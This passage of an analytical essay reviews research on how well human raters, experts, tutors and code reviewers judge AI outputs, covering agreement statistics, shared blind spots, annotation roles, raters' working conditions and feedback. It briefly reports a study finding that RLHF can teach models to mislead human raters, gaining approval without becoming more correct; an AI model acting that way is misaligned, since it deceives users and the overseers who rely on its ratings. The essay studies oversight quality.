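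All three models date from 2024, so these results can't show whether the same words would identify text from a model released two years later. They suggest that relying on many cues is safer than relying on a favourite one, and that a valid cue can stop working abruptly, with a single model release. Russell and colleagues studied signs of authorship, not factual accuracy, and a reply full of "crucial" and "testament" can still be right. There is much less evidence on cues to actual faults, and the planted scores in the video experiment suggest mainly that large errors are easier to notice than small ones.

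Cues to faults may also stop being useful sooner than cues to authorship, because developers have a stronger reason to train them out of models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model on human approval can raise the approval it receives while barely improving its correctness.

The obvious precaution is to retest each reviewer whenever the model changes, using the new model's outputs with known answers. Checking only the team's joint verdicts would not be enough, because on the last set of articles the five experts' joint verdicts were all correct even though one expert missed every AI-written article.

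## Whether agreement among reviewers can replace outcomes

In the experiments where feedback helped, the researchers knew the right answers, but most rating projects don't have them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need to pay people to label data if the right answer for every item were already known. Project managers therefore build a standard from people's opinions.

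Usually, two or more raters judge each output separately, and the manager keeps the majority's verdict, which researchers call a silver label. If the raters split, a senior colleague may look at the item and decide. Experts label a smaller set of outputs, called gold items. The manager also calculates how well the raters agree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the standard reason, that raters who agree probably understand the instructions in the same way and will apply them consistently.

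A project can use these labels to give raters prompt feedback, but the feedback shows only whether they agreed with the adjudicator, even when the labels are called "gold". Raters who hear the adjudicator's verdicts every week will get better at predicting them. The manager will then see agreement rise, whether or not the raters are finding more faults.

Majority voting works only for faults that most raters would notice. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of noticing a fault, a majority of three will catch 65% of such faults and a majority of eleven will catch 75%. But if the fault is subtle and each rater has only a 40% chance, a majority of three will catch 35% and a majority of eleven only 25%, so adding raters makes the labels worse. If a single flag were enough to send a reply to a specialist, three raters would catch 78% of the subtle faults, although the specialist would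 also see more false alarms.

Gold labels also have weaknesses. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, it is safer for experts to grade outputs before seeing a machine's score, because people who see a score first tend to accept it even when it is wrong. But grading without help is slow and difficult. The essay also cites a 2024 study in which Shankar and colleagues found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they see, so the first fifty gold labels may follow a different standard from the last fifty. The essay recommends that experts decide what information a good reply needs, and that a language model then search the replies for it.

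### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which raters agree, but it is misleading when most outputs are sound. Two raters who each flag 5% of replies at random will agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most widely used agreement statistics, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for yes-or-no verdicts by two raters is the share of items on which they differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled and reassigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as shuffled labels would, and negative when they agree less often. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and labels with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

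Alpha measures reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated. Validity is whether the measurement is correct, and Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree while misinterpreting a concept in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 medical replies are faulty. Ten recommend a wrong dose, and ten omit a dangerous cause, like the reply about the sore calf. One pair of raters always notices wrong doses but never notices omissions, and each rater also flags one sound reply by mistake. In another pair, each rater catches 15 of the 20 faults, but they miss different ones.

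| | Raters with the same blind spot | Raters with different blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faults each rater caught | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Faults that neither caught | 10 | 0 |
| Sound replies each flagged | 1 | 0 |
| Replies on which they disagreed | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Alpha | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The first pair gave 200 labels, 22 flags and 178 passes. If those labels were shuffled, the raters would be expected to disagree on 2 × 22 × 178/(200 × 199), or 19.7%, of the replies. They actually disagreed on 2%, so alpha is 1 − 0.02/0.197, or 0.90. A manager using the conventional threshold would keep this pair and retrain the other, although the other pair is more accurate and its raters together found every fault.

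Low agreement is more informative about accuracy than high agreement. If two raters give opposite verdicts on a question of fact, one of them must be wrong, so if they differ on 20% of items, their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement does not show that the error rate is low, because both raters may be wrong about the same items.

### When reviewers agree that nothing is wrong

Cecil and Freedman (2026) report in *Beyond Majority Vote* that medical reviewers share blind spots. They asked medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Each of 1,741 sections had at least two readers, all of whom thought it contained a claim. The readers were unanimous on 77% of these sections, but they all reported an error in only six.

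The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5 search for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no reader had flagged. Medical experts judged these sections, those on which the readers had disagreed, and a few others. The experts rejected only about 62 of all the sections GPT-5 had flagged, so they must have found errors in at least about 327 of the 389. They also judged 35 sections where the researchers expected an error, because they had worded the question to provoke one, but neither the readers nor GPT-5 had reported it.

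The experts may have been too ready to find errors. They saw comments describing the suspected error before settling on a verdict, and they judged most of the sections faulty. The search experiments suggest that people lower their threshold in those conditions. But even if a third of the 327 verdicts were mistaken, the readers would have passed more than 200 faulty sections without anyone objecting.

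Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections. They agreed on 81% of them, but their alpha was only 0.05 because 202 of their 228 labels were "error", and shuffled labels in those proportions would agree about 80% of the time. The low alpha doesn't show that the experts were guessing, because a batch where almost everything seems faulty gives them little opportunity to show that they can tell faulty sections from sound ones. But they disagreed on 22 sections, so at least 22 of their 228 labels (9.6%) were wrong, assuming that each section either contained an error or did not.

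Cecil and Freedman also had fact-checkers search for evidence on the same sections, and the fact-checkers disagreed with the medical experts on 27% of them. A developer's gold labels could therefore depend considerably on which profession it hired to write them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Agreement can be low even among specialists who have discussed the scoring rules. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Four models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, each wrote 90 of the replies. After a 90-minute session to practise and compare scores, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

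The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. The researchers rated anything below 0.40 as poor, and all eight qualities fell below that.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
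| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that could be more dangerous. Their scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox". The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

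The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, while Rater A gave scores from 3 to 5. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not present its reply as therapy.

This pattern explains the negative alpha. If A always gave a 4 and C always gave a 2, their scores would never match, while shuffled scores would match about half the time. A negative alpha therefore doesn't mean the two ranked the replies in opposite orders. A developer could correct for a harsh rater by comparing each score with that rater's average, but this would help little here because C gave nearly every reply the same score.

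Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible philosophies of care. They argue that an average of the psychiatrists' scores reflects nobody's judgment, and that averaging is a policy decision about whose errors to accept. They also doubt that adjudication would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. Longer training might produce agreement, but perhaps only because the psychiatrists had learned to conform. They recommend recording each expert's approach alongside the scores and treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human oversight.

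The objection to averaging is convincing for boundaries. The three psychiatrists' average scores were 3.8, 3.5 and 2.1, and their mean of about 3.2 doesn't reflect any of their views on what a chatbot should disclose. But averaging helps when raters are estimating the same thing and make different mistakes. Across all the qualities, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.27 for one psychiatrist to 0.53 for the average of three, which is still low but much better.

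The scoring guide may have caused some of the disagreement that the researchers attribute to philosophy. A score of 4 for boundaries required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, when warranted, a recommendation to seek professional care. The guide had no rule for scoring a reply that recommended care but didn't clearly state the chatbot's role. If the psychiatrists had been asked about each feature separately, they would probably have agreed almost perfectly on what the reply contained. They could still have disagreed about how much a missing statement matters.

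Jafari and colleagues may also have misread the harm scores. On the guide's scale, 5 meant no foreseeable harm, but they interpret Rater C's high scores (4.7 for severity and 4.8 for likelihood) as a sign that C saw the most harm, and they count this as evidence that C was consistently strict. If C followed the guide, the scores mean that C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so the researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from individual raters scoring inconsistently.

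Other studies find different patterns of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large collection of medical test cases for AI. Which physician gave the verdict accounts for only 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% is specific to the case and not explained by the study's other factors. Correcting for harsh and lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement. By contrast, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found stable individual tendencies among people judging whether one sentence follows from another. Managers need to know which pattern they have before choosing a remedy, and an overall alpha doesn't distinguish between the two.

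### Whether professional skill carries over

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, make a more optimistic case for relying on experts. They suggest that important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Professionals in these fields have spent years learning real regularities from feedback, so they could bring a skill to AI evaluation that they would never have acquired by rating chatbots. All the researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion.

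Forum AI tries to transfer this skill through written standards. Its interviewers show senior experts AI outputs and ask which cues they noticed and what would have changed their judgment. A small group turns the answers into rules with examples, and other experts apply the rules independently. Where those experts keep disagreeing, the group revises the rules. A senior expert settles the remaining disputes, except for serious disagreements, which a larger panel decides by majority vote. Forum AI then builds an automated judge to reproduce the resulting labels.

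Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts labelled each set of items not used to develop the automated judge.

| Judgment | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
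| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The first three figures exceed the organisation's minimum of 0.67, although the confidence intervals for two of them extend well below it. These figures are much higher than the psychiatrists', so clear rules may well help experts apply a standard consistently. But the figures measure agreement between two people, not whether their judgments are correct. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different standards.

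The highest agreement was on a question that is largely a matter of definition. Experts with a list of categories can agree that an article is journalism without knowing whether it supports the chatbot's claim. Forum AI's standards also cover factual accuracy, where independent evidence could show the experts were wrong. The researchers have left the accuracy results for later work.

The automated judge agreed closely with the experts about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance. Two AI agents that had to devise their own criteria scored 0.03 and 0.30. Written standards can evidently convey experts' distinctions to a machine. But the researchers marked the agents against definitions the agents did not know, so the gap in scores does not show that the experts' distinctions were right.

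The argument also depends on whether the professionals had good feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Shanteau in support, but he placed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professions that performed poorly, and physicians among both the good and the poor performers. Psychiatrists have particularly poor feedback on suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Years of practice may therefore give a psychiatrist little skill in judging whether a chatbot's reply makes suicide more likely.

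Doctors get good feedback on some diagnoses. A doctor who suspects a clot in a sore calf can order a scan and see the result the same day. That doctor should notice when a chatbot's reply doesn't mention clots, because the user's message contains the relevant cues, such as pain in only one leg and a long flight. The skill probably carries over here, and even a doctor who had never rated a chatbot would have an advantage over an untrained rater.

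Rating a chatbot's advice also requires predicting what the user will do after reading it, which a doctor in a clinic seldom has to do. The doctor can press on the calf, ask about the patient's history and call back the next day, but the chatbot's user may never send another message. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine the reader and may each imagine someone different. A doctor who has learned from thousands of patients which calf symptoms are dangerous may have had no feedback on whether a sentence in the fourth paragraph of a reply gets people to go to hospital. This would be fractionated expertise, and a confident doctor might not notice the limits of their skill.

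Researchers could test how far clinical skill carries over to judging chatbot replies by using old patient records in which scans and laboratory tests confirmed the diagnosis. A chatbot would answer each patient's first description of the symptoms, and doctors and untrained raters would say which replies could dangerously delay treatment. Researchers would check these judgments against the diagnoses, so the doctors could not score well merely by agreeing with one another. Reviewers also need to anticipate how people will act on a reply, so both groups would try to predict what volunteers say they would do after reading each one.

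### Whether there is a fact to learn

One of the psychiatrists said that "there's no blood test for a good response". That could mean that there is a fact about which response is better but nobody can observe it, or that there is no such fact. Disagreement alone doesn't show which, since doctors can also disagree about whether a patient has a clot before a scan gives the answer. Some questions about a response are factual even if nobody records the answer, such as whether it makes a suicidal person more likely to seek help. Others are partly about values, such as whether a chatbot should repeat that it is an AI when this might drive some users away.

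*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training models on people's ratings. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they provide evidence about something independent of the designers, such as a fact about the world or a community's opinion. Under the authority model, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, much as a small legislature would.

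Coyne does not discuss outcome feedback, but a rater's role determines what it would mean for the rater to be wrong. The examples in the table are his, and the last two columns contain inferences from them about feedback.

| Role | Example | What could show that a rating was wrong? | Suitable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers' view | Gold items labelled by the designers |
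| Evidence about a fact | Is the chatbot right about a medication dose? | A reliable reference or patients' outcomes | Checks and outcomes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative survey | Survey results |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Possibly nothing | Information about consequences, but no "right answer" |

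In extension, the goal is for reviewers to agree with the designers, so gold items can give prompt and unequivocal feedback. Coyne's main example is the OpenAI team that trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, in 2022. The team said it was aligning the model to the team's own preferences, and it chose raters partly by whether they reached at least 75% agreement with its labels.

Outcome feedback matters most when raters supply evidence about facts. High agreement among them, as measured by alpha, is then reassuring only to the extent that they make independent mistakes. When raters supply evidence about a community's views, their disagreement can be informative. If 60% of the community find a word offensive and 40% do not, representative raters should disagree in roughly those proportions, and a manager who pushed them towards consensus would destroy that information.

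When raters have the authority to decide the answer, telling them they gave the "wrong" one would defeat the purpose of consulting them. They may still want to know what happened after earlier decisions, just as legislators want to know whether a law worked. Knowing this would help them decide what they want, but it would not provide a score for their past votes.

A single rating task often combines several of these roles. The InstructGPT team told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that raters given such instructions can't tell whether to report the company's view, the community's or their own. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement in such projects, and recommends collecting each kind of judgment separately.

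In the sore calf example, a developer could first ask whether the reply mentions a clot, which anyone can check. A doctor could judge how dangerous it would be to wait a week. Deciding how strongly to alarm the many users with harmless soreness for the sake of the few with clots is a value judgment. Reviewers can learn from outcomes how common each kind of user is, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death.

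### Ratings without a settled opinion

Even when a project wants only people's preferences, raters may not have stable ones to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two existing collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the pairs. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three routine chatbot greetings in reply to "Hello".

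The researchers attribute many of these contradictions to "non-attitudes", a term from opinion research for answers people give when they hold no real opinion. They examined 44 contradictory pairs in which the exchanges were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. These classifications are plausible, but they depend on the researchers' reading of the content, because nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed.

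Raters also contradicted themselves when judging harm. The second collection, PluriHarms, contained pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's harm scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

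Inattention could explain some of the changes, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks. The cause matters less for feedback when there is a fact to learn, such as whether a request would help someone sabotage a reactor. A rater who scores equivalent requests 100 and 0 is using the cues inconsistently, and training might help. But if a rater has no opinion about a greeting, training them towards the majority's score would create one, which project staff could then mistake for a human preference.

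Repeating some items is an easy way to detect unreliable judgment, and it requires neither outcomes nor other raters. If a rater reverses 20% of their verdicts when yes-or-no questions of fact are repeated, at least 10% of their verdicts across the two rounds must be wrong. A consistent rater may still make the same errors each time, or may always take "helpful" to mean something other than what the project intended.

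Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results in ways that are hard to interpret. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They may have understood the dangers better, but a rater who gave every request a score of 100 would also be consistent. A developer that selects raters for consistency should therefore check that they can also recognise harmless requests.

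## What reviewers are told in real work

Gold items and repeated questions can train reviewers only if someone tells them the results. Outsiders can rarely see whether this happens, because raters often sign non-disclosure agreements and technology companies say little about the firms that employ the raters. Most of the evidence on raters comes from their own accounts. For code reviewers, there are also company records.

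### What paid raters hear about their work

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) is one of the more detailed recent surveys. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents included search raters, fact-checkers and people who evaluate chatbots. They worked for 28 vendors, the firms that supply such workers to technology companies.

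Only 14% of respondents said that their employer had made it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. Half found the requirements somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. One person who had worked for several platforms complained of not learning why a platform had rejected a piece of work, and asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" A rejection without a reason may come quickly, but it is ambiguous, because the rater may have misjudged the answer or broken a formatting rule, or the checker may have been careless.

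Some raters do receive scores. A Telus worker said his employer graded him weekly on quality-control tasks, which sound like gold items, but did not train him for the harder work he was getting several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to be 97% accurate, although their guidelines did not cover the range of answers they saw.

A 97% target works only if the answer key is nearly perfect. If 5% of the labels on yes-or-no items are wrong, a rater who answers every item correctly will score 95% and fail, so raters can pass only by learning some of the key's mistakes.

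Raters can sometimes appeal against a mark. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said someone without that background had marked down one of their answers. Managers often told raters to raise their average by submitting more good work instead of appealing. This leaves the disagreement unsettled, so neither the rater nor the checker finds out who was right, though it may help the rater keep the job.

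Suspensions can be even less informative. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended. A former Outlier worker received a notice about violating community guidelines, then what looked like a template email from the support team. Three months later, a manager got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automatic system had flagged the account for no good reason.

Raters also hear about changes to their instructions. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Nobody has checked that guess. Frequent revisions make scores harder to interpret, though, because a rater's work may be scored against guidelines issued after it was done.

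According to the union's report, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge to someone else, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training could then approve the reply about the sore calf because its account of muscle strain was clear. The old rule at least made raters consider whether a question was beyond them, though people with fractionated expertise find that hard to judge.

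In one case, workers did learn of actual errors. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering a client's complaints about mistakes. The client wanted them to prove that its AI tool had introduced the mistakes, so they searched through old versions of the text. Such a search could teach writers which of the tool's errors they tend to miss. But its purpose was to assign blame, and the writers were supposed to fix all errors, whatever their source, before the client saw them.

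### How far to trust these accounts

The survey can't show how common these experiences are. The union tested its questionnaire on its own members and then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The report also makes some results sound worse than they are. It says that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Only 46% said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month.

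Press reports describe similar conditions, but they are not fully independent. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes the Guardian, which spoke to ten raters who said they worked in silos and faced tightening deadlines. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), reposts the Guardian's investigation, which quotes the rater Rachael Sawyer. She had spoken to The Nation (2025) a few months earlier, so the two articles do not count as separate observations.

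The companies have said little in reply. GlobalLogic declined to comment for the article in The Nation. In an AFP report, OpenAI said that it takes appropriate action when suppliers breach their contracts, which does not address whether raters are told if their verdicts were right.

Dismissals and cancelled projects are easier to confirm than complaints about unclear scores. According to AFP, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026, after Meta ended its contract there. Raters who lose their jobs this way learn nothing from it about their accuracy.

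These departures also make it harder to tell raters about outcomes later. The union's respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and some projects last only days. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a worker it calls Katya. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Managers called the developer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

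If a user were harmed a year later by advice that Katya's criteria had rewarded, the news would have to pass from the user to the developer, then to Mercor, and then to someone who no longer worked on the project. The chain can be longer. Arends cites research by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit, which found that five large technology companies together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Each firm in the chain would have to keep records of who judged what, and would gain little from it.

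### Quick feedback about speed

Many raters get prompt and unequivocal feedback on how fast they work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a communications specialist who enjoyed watching her earnings rise in real time on a dashboard. The client then sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that took longer. A Sama worker told Arends that Meta's tracking system recorded her daily productivity and her bathroom breaks.

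In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A rater who spends ten minutes on a task but is paid for five loses $1.25 at the survey's median wage of $15 an hour.

This makes rating a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense. A rater who approves the reply about the sore calf without looking anything up finishes sooner and sees the benefit within minutes, but never hears about the clot. With experience, raters will learn which checks they can skip unnoticed. The pressure to skip checks varies, since Katya's tasks at Mercor each took several hours and she liked the work.

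Managers also tell raters when they break rules about how to work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. Developers have good reason to forbid this, since they are paying for human judgment. But a rater can copy a correct verdict from a chatbot or reach a wrong one without help, so enforcing the rule does not show raters whether their verdicts were right.

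### Eight tutors and an AI teaching assistant

Two linked studies by Cedric Faas and his colleagues in university teaching offer some evidence of what would happen if a manager tried to give raters better feedback, which raters' complaints don't show. The reviewers knew the subject and, in the later study, reported a manageable workload.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) started with four workshops with people from psychology and computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check how an OpenAI model had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answers that the AI gave undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline cases.

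The participants wanted to understand their own role and the AI's abilities, to contribute something meaningful, and to discuss cases with colleagues. The researchers combined these wishes with a theory of good work to produce twelve recommendations for designing review software, including one to give reviewers feedback on their performance.

The researchers then tried some of these ideas in a real job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors also taught weekly tutorials and marked exercises.

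At first the tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before exposing students to any changes. The tutors disliked the uncertainty, and one said they "don't know whether it helps". In questionnaires, only one tutor reported a stronger sense of mastery in the ninth week than in the fifth, and some reported a weaker one.

In the ninth week, the researchers added five features to the review software. They also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it would keep explanations short and give away less in its hints. The table shows what the tutors could learn about their judgments from each change.

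| Change | What tutors could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Feedback inbox | What someone else thought of their comments |
| New instructions for the assistant | Whether its behaviour changed after their comments |
| Sharing chats with other tutors | How colleagues saw the same chat |
| Saving chats for later | Nothing directly, though one tutor saved chats to discuss with colleagues |
| Sending messages to students | Very little, because students could not reply |
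| Filtering chats by features such as length | Nothing, though it made the work less repetitive |

After these changes, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But the tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. They had seen the assistant change only once, and one tutor complained that the comments did not continuously lead to "actual improvements". Another liked the feedback inbox but wanted comments more often and in real time.

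The questionnaire's three items on mastery covered whether the task itself provided information about performance, whether other people gave feedback, and whether the goals were clear. A feedback inbox should raise the score on the second item even if every message in it is wrong. The questionnaire did not measure whether the tutors judged the chats correctly, so the result shows that they noticed they were getting more feedback, but not that they found more of the assistant's mistakes.

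The study also can't show which change raised the scores, because all six came at once and every tutor got them. The tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. They had also gained experience by then, although most of them had improved little with experience between the fifth and ninth weeks. Faas and colleagues regard eight people as too few for statistical tests and rely mainly on what the tutors said in two workshops.

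The tutors' comments were sometimes inconsistent. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and seen it "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no software could fix this, because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. They think the teaching team or the developer has to choose a standard and take responsibility for it, or whichever tutor reads the chat will make the choice.

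This argument is convincing for questions such as how much of a solution a hint should reveal. In Coyne's terms, the tutors were extending the views of a teaching team that had not yet stated them. The argument applies much less to the statistics itself. Somebody can check the assistant's formulas against a textbook, and could have told the tutors which wrong ones they had missed.

The course also had evidence of what students learned. The tutors marked the students' exercises, so they probably saw some of the misunderstandings the assistant had caused or failed to correct, but they couldn't connect these with particular chats because the chats were anonymous. The course team could have matched the chats with the exercises without showing names, and told each tutor how students did on an exercise after chats the tutor had considered harmless. That would have been outcome feedback, though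 noisy, since students also learn from lectures and each other. It would also have exposed more of the students' work to analysis, and Faas and colleagues warn that what helps reviewers can conflict with students' privacy.

### What happens to code after approval

Feedback for reviewers should be much better in software. The article in 凤凰网 points out that a computer can test whether code runs, while no objective test can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Programmers also keep detailed records. A proposed change to the code, called a pull request, usually shows who wrote it, who reviewed it and when it was merged into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it with another pull request.

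*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

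| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

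Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. Human review became thinner mainly because there was much more code to read.

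Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines of code in early 2024. For code with no detectable AI involvement, the figure was 46%. Wordier code may explain part of the decline, since the same number of comments spread over more lines gives a lower rate.

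*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. If such a change later fails, there may be no reviewer to learn from it.

### Whether a revert reaches the person who approved the change

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a revert. Somebody has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted, so if the proportion of faulty changes doubled while the proportion of faults noticed halved, the revert rate would stay the same. This is at least possible with fewer people reading the code closely.

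In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This figure measures how often AI-written changes undid earlier ones, not how often people had to undo AI-written changes.

The study counts reverts but doesn't trace each one to the reviewer who approved the original change. The person who wrote the faulty code will probably hear about it, since someone has to repair it. The reviewer may have moved on to another project and may never find out. The company could notify reviewers automatically, because its records include every review and every revert.

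Such notices would be useful but infrequent. Before the target, roughly 3% of the company's pull requests were reverts, estimated by subtracting the other types from the total. If 3% of approvals ended in a revert, a reviewer who approved 40 changes a month would get about 14 notices a year. By chance alone, the number could easily be 10 or 18, so an annual count could not reliably distinguish a good reviewer from a slightly worse one.

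Reviewers could still learn something from each notice if it included the fault and the original code, and they would learn more if they had written down a reason for approving the change. For example, a reviewer who had written that the code handled empty files correctly could see which belief was wrong. After a silent approval, nobody can tell whether the reviewer misjudged the faulty line or never read it. At this company, about half of all pull requests received only silent approval from human reviewers.

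Reverts are also an ambiguous signal, since a team may undo a sound change if it conflicts with another or if plans change. They also cover only changes the company merged, which fell from 91% to 85% of all pull requests over the period.

Later bug fixes are far more common than reverts but harder to connect with a particular approval. He and colleagues found that after about 45% of merged changes, the developer opened a bug fix in the same code repository within a week. A reviewer who received a warning each time would soon ignore the warnings, because developers constantly fix things unrelated to their last change.

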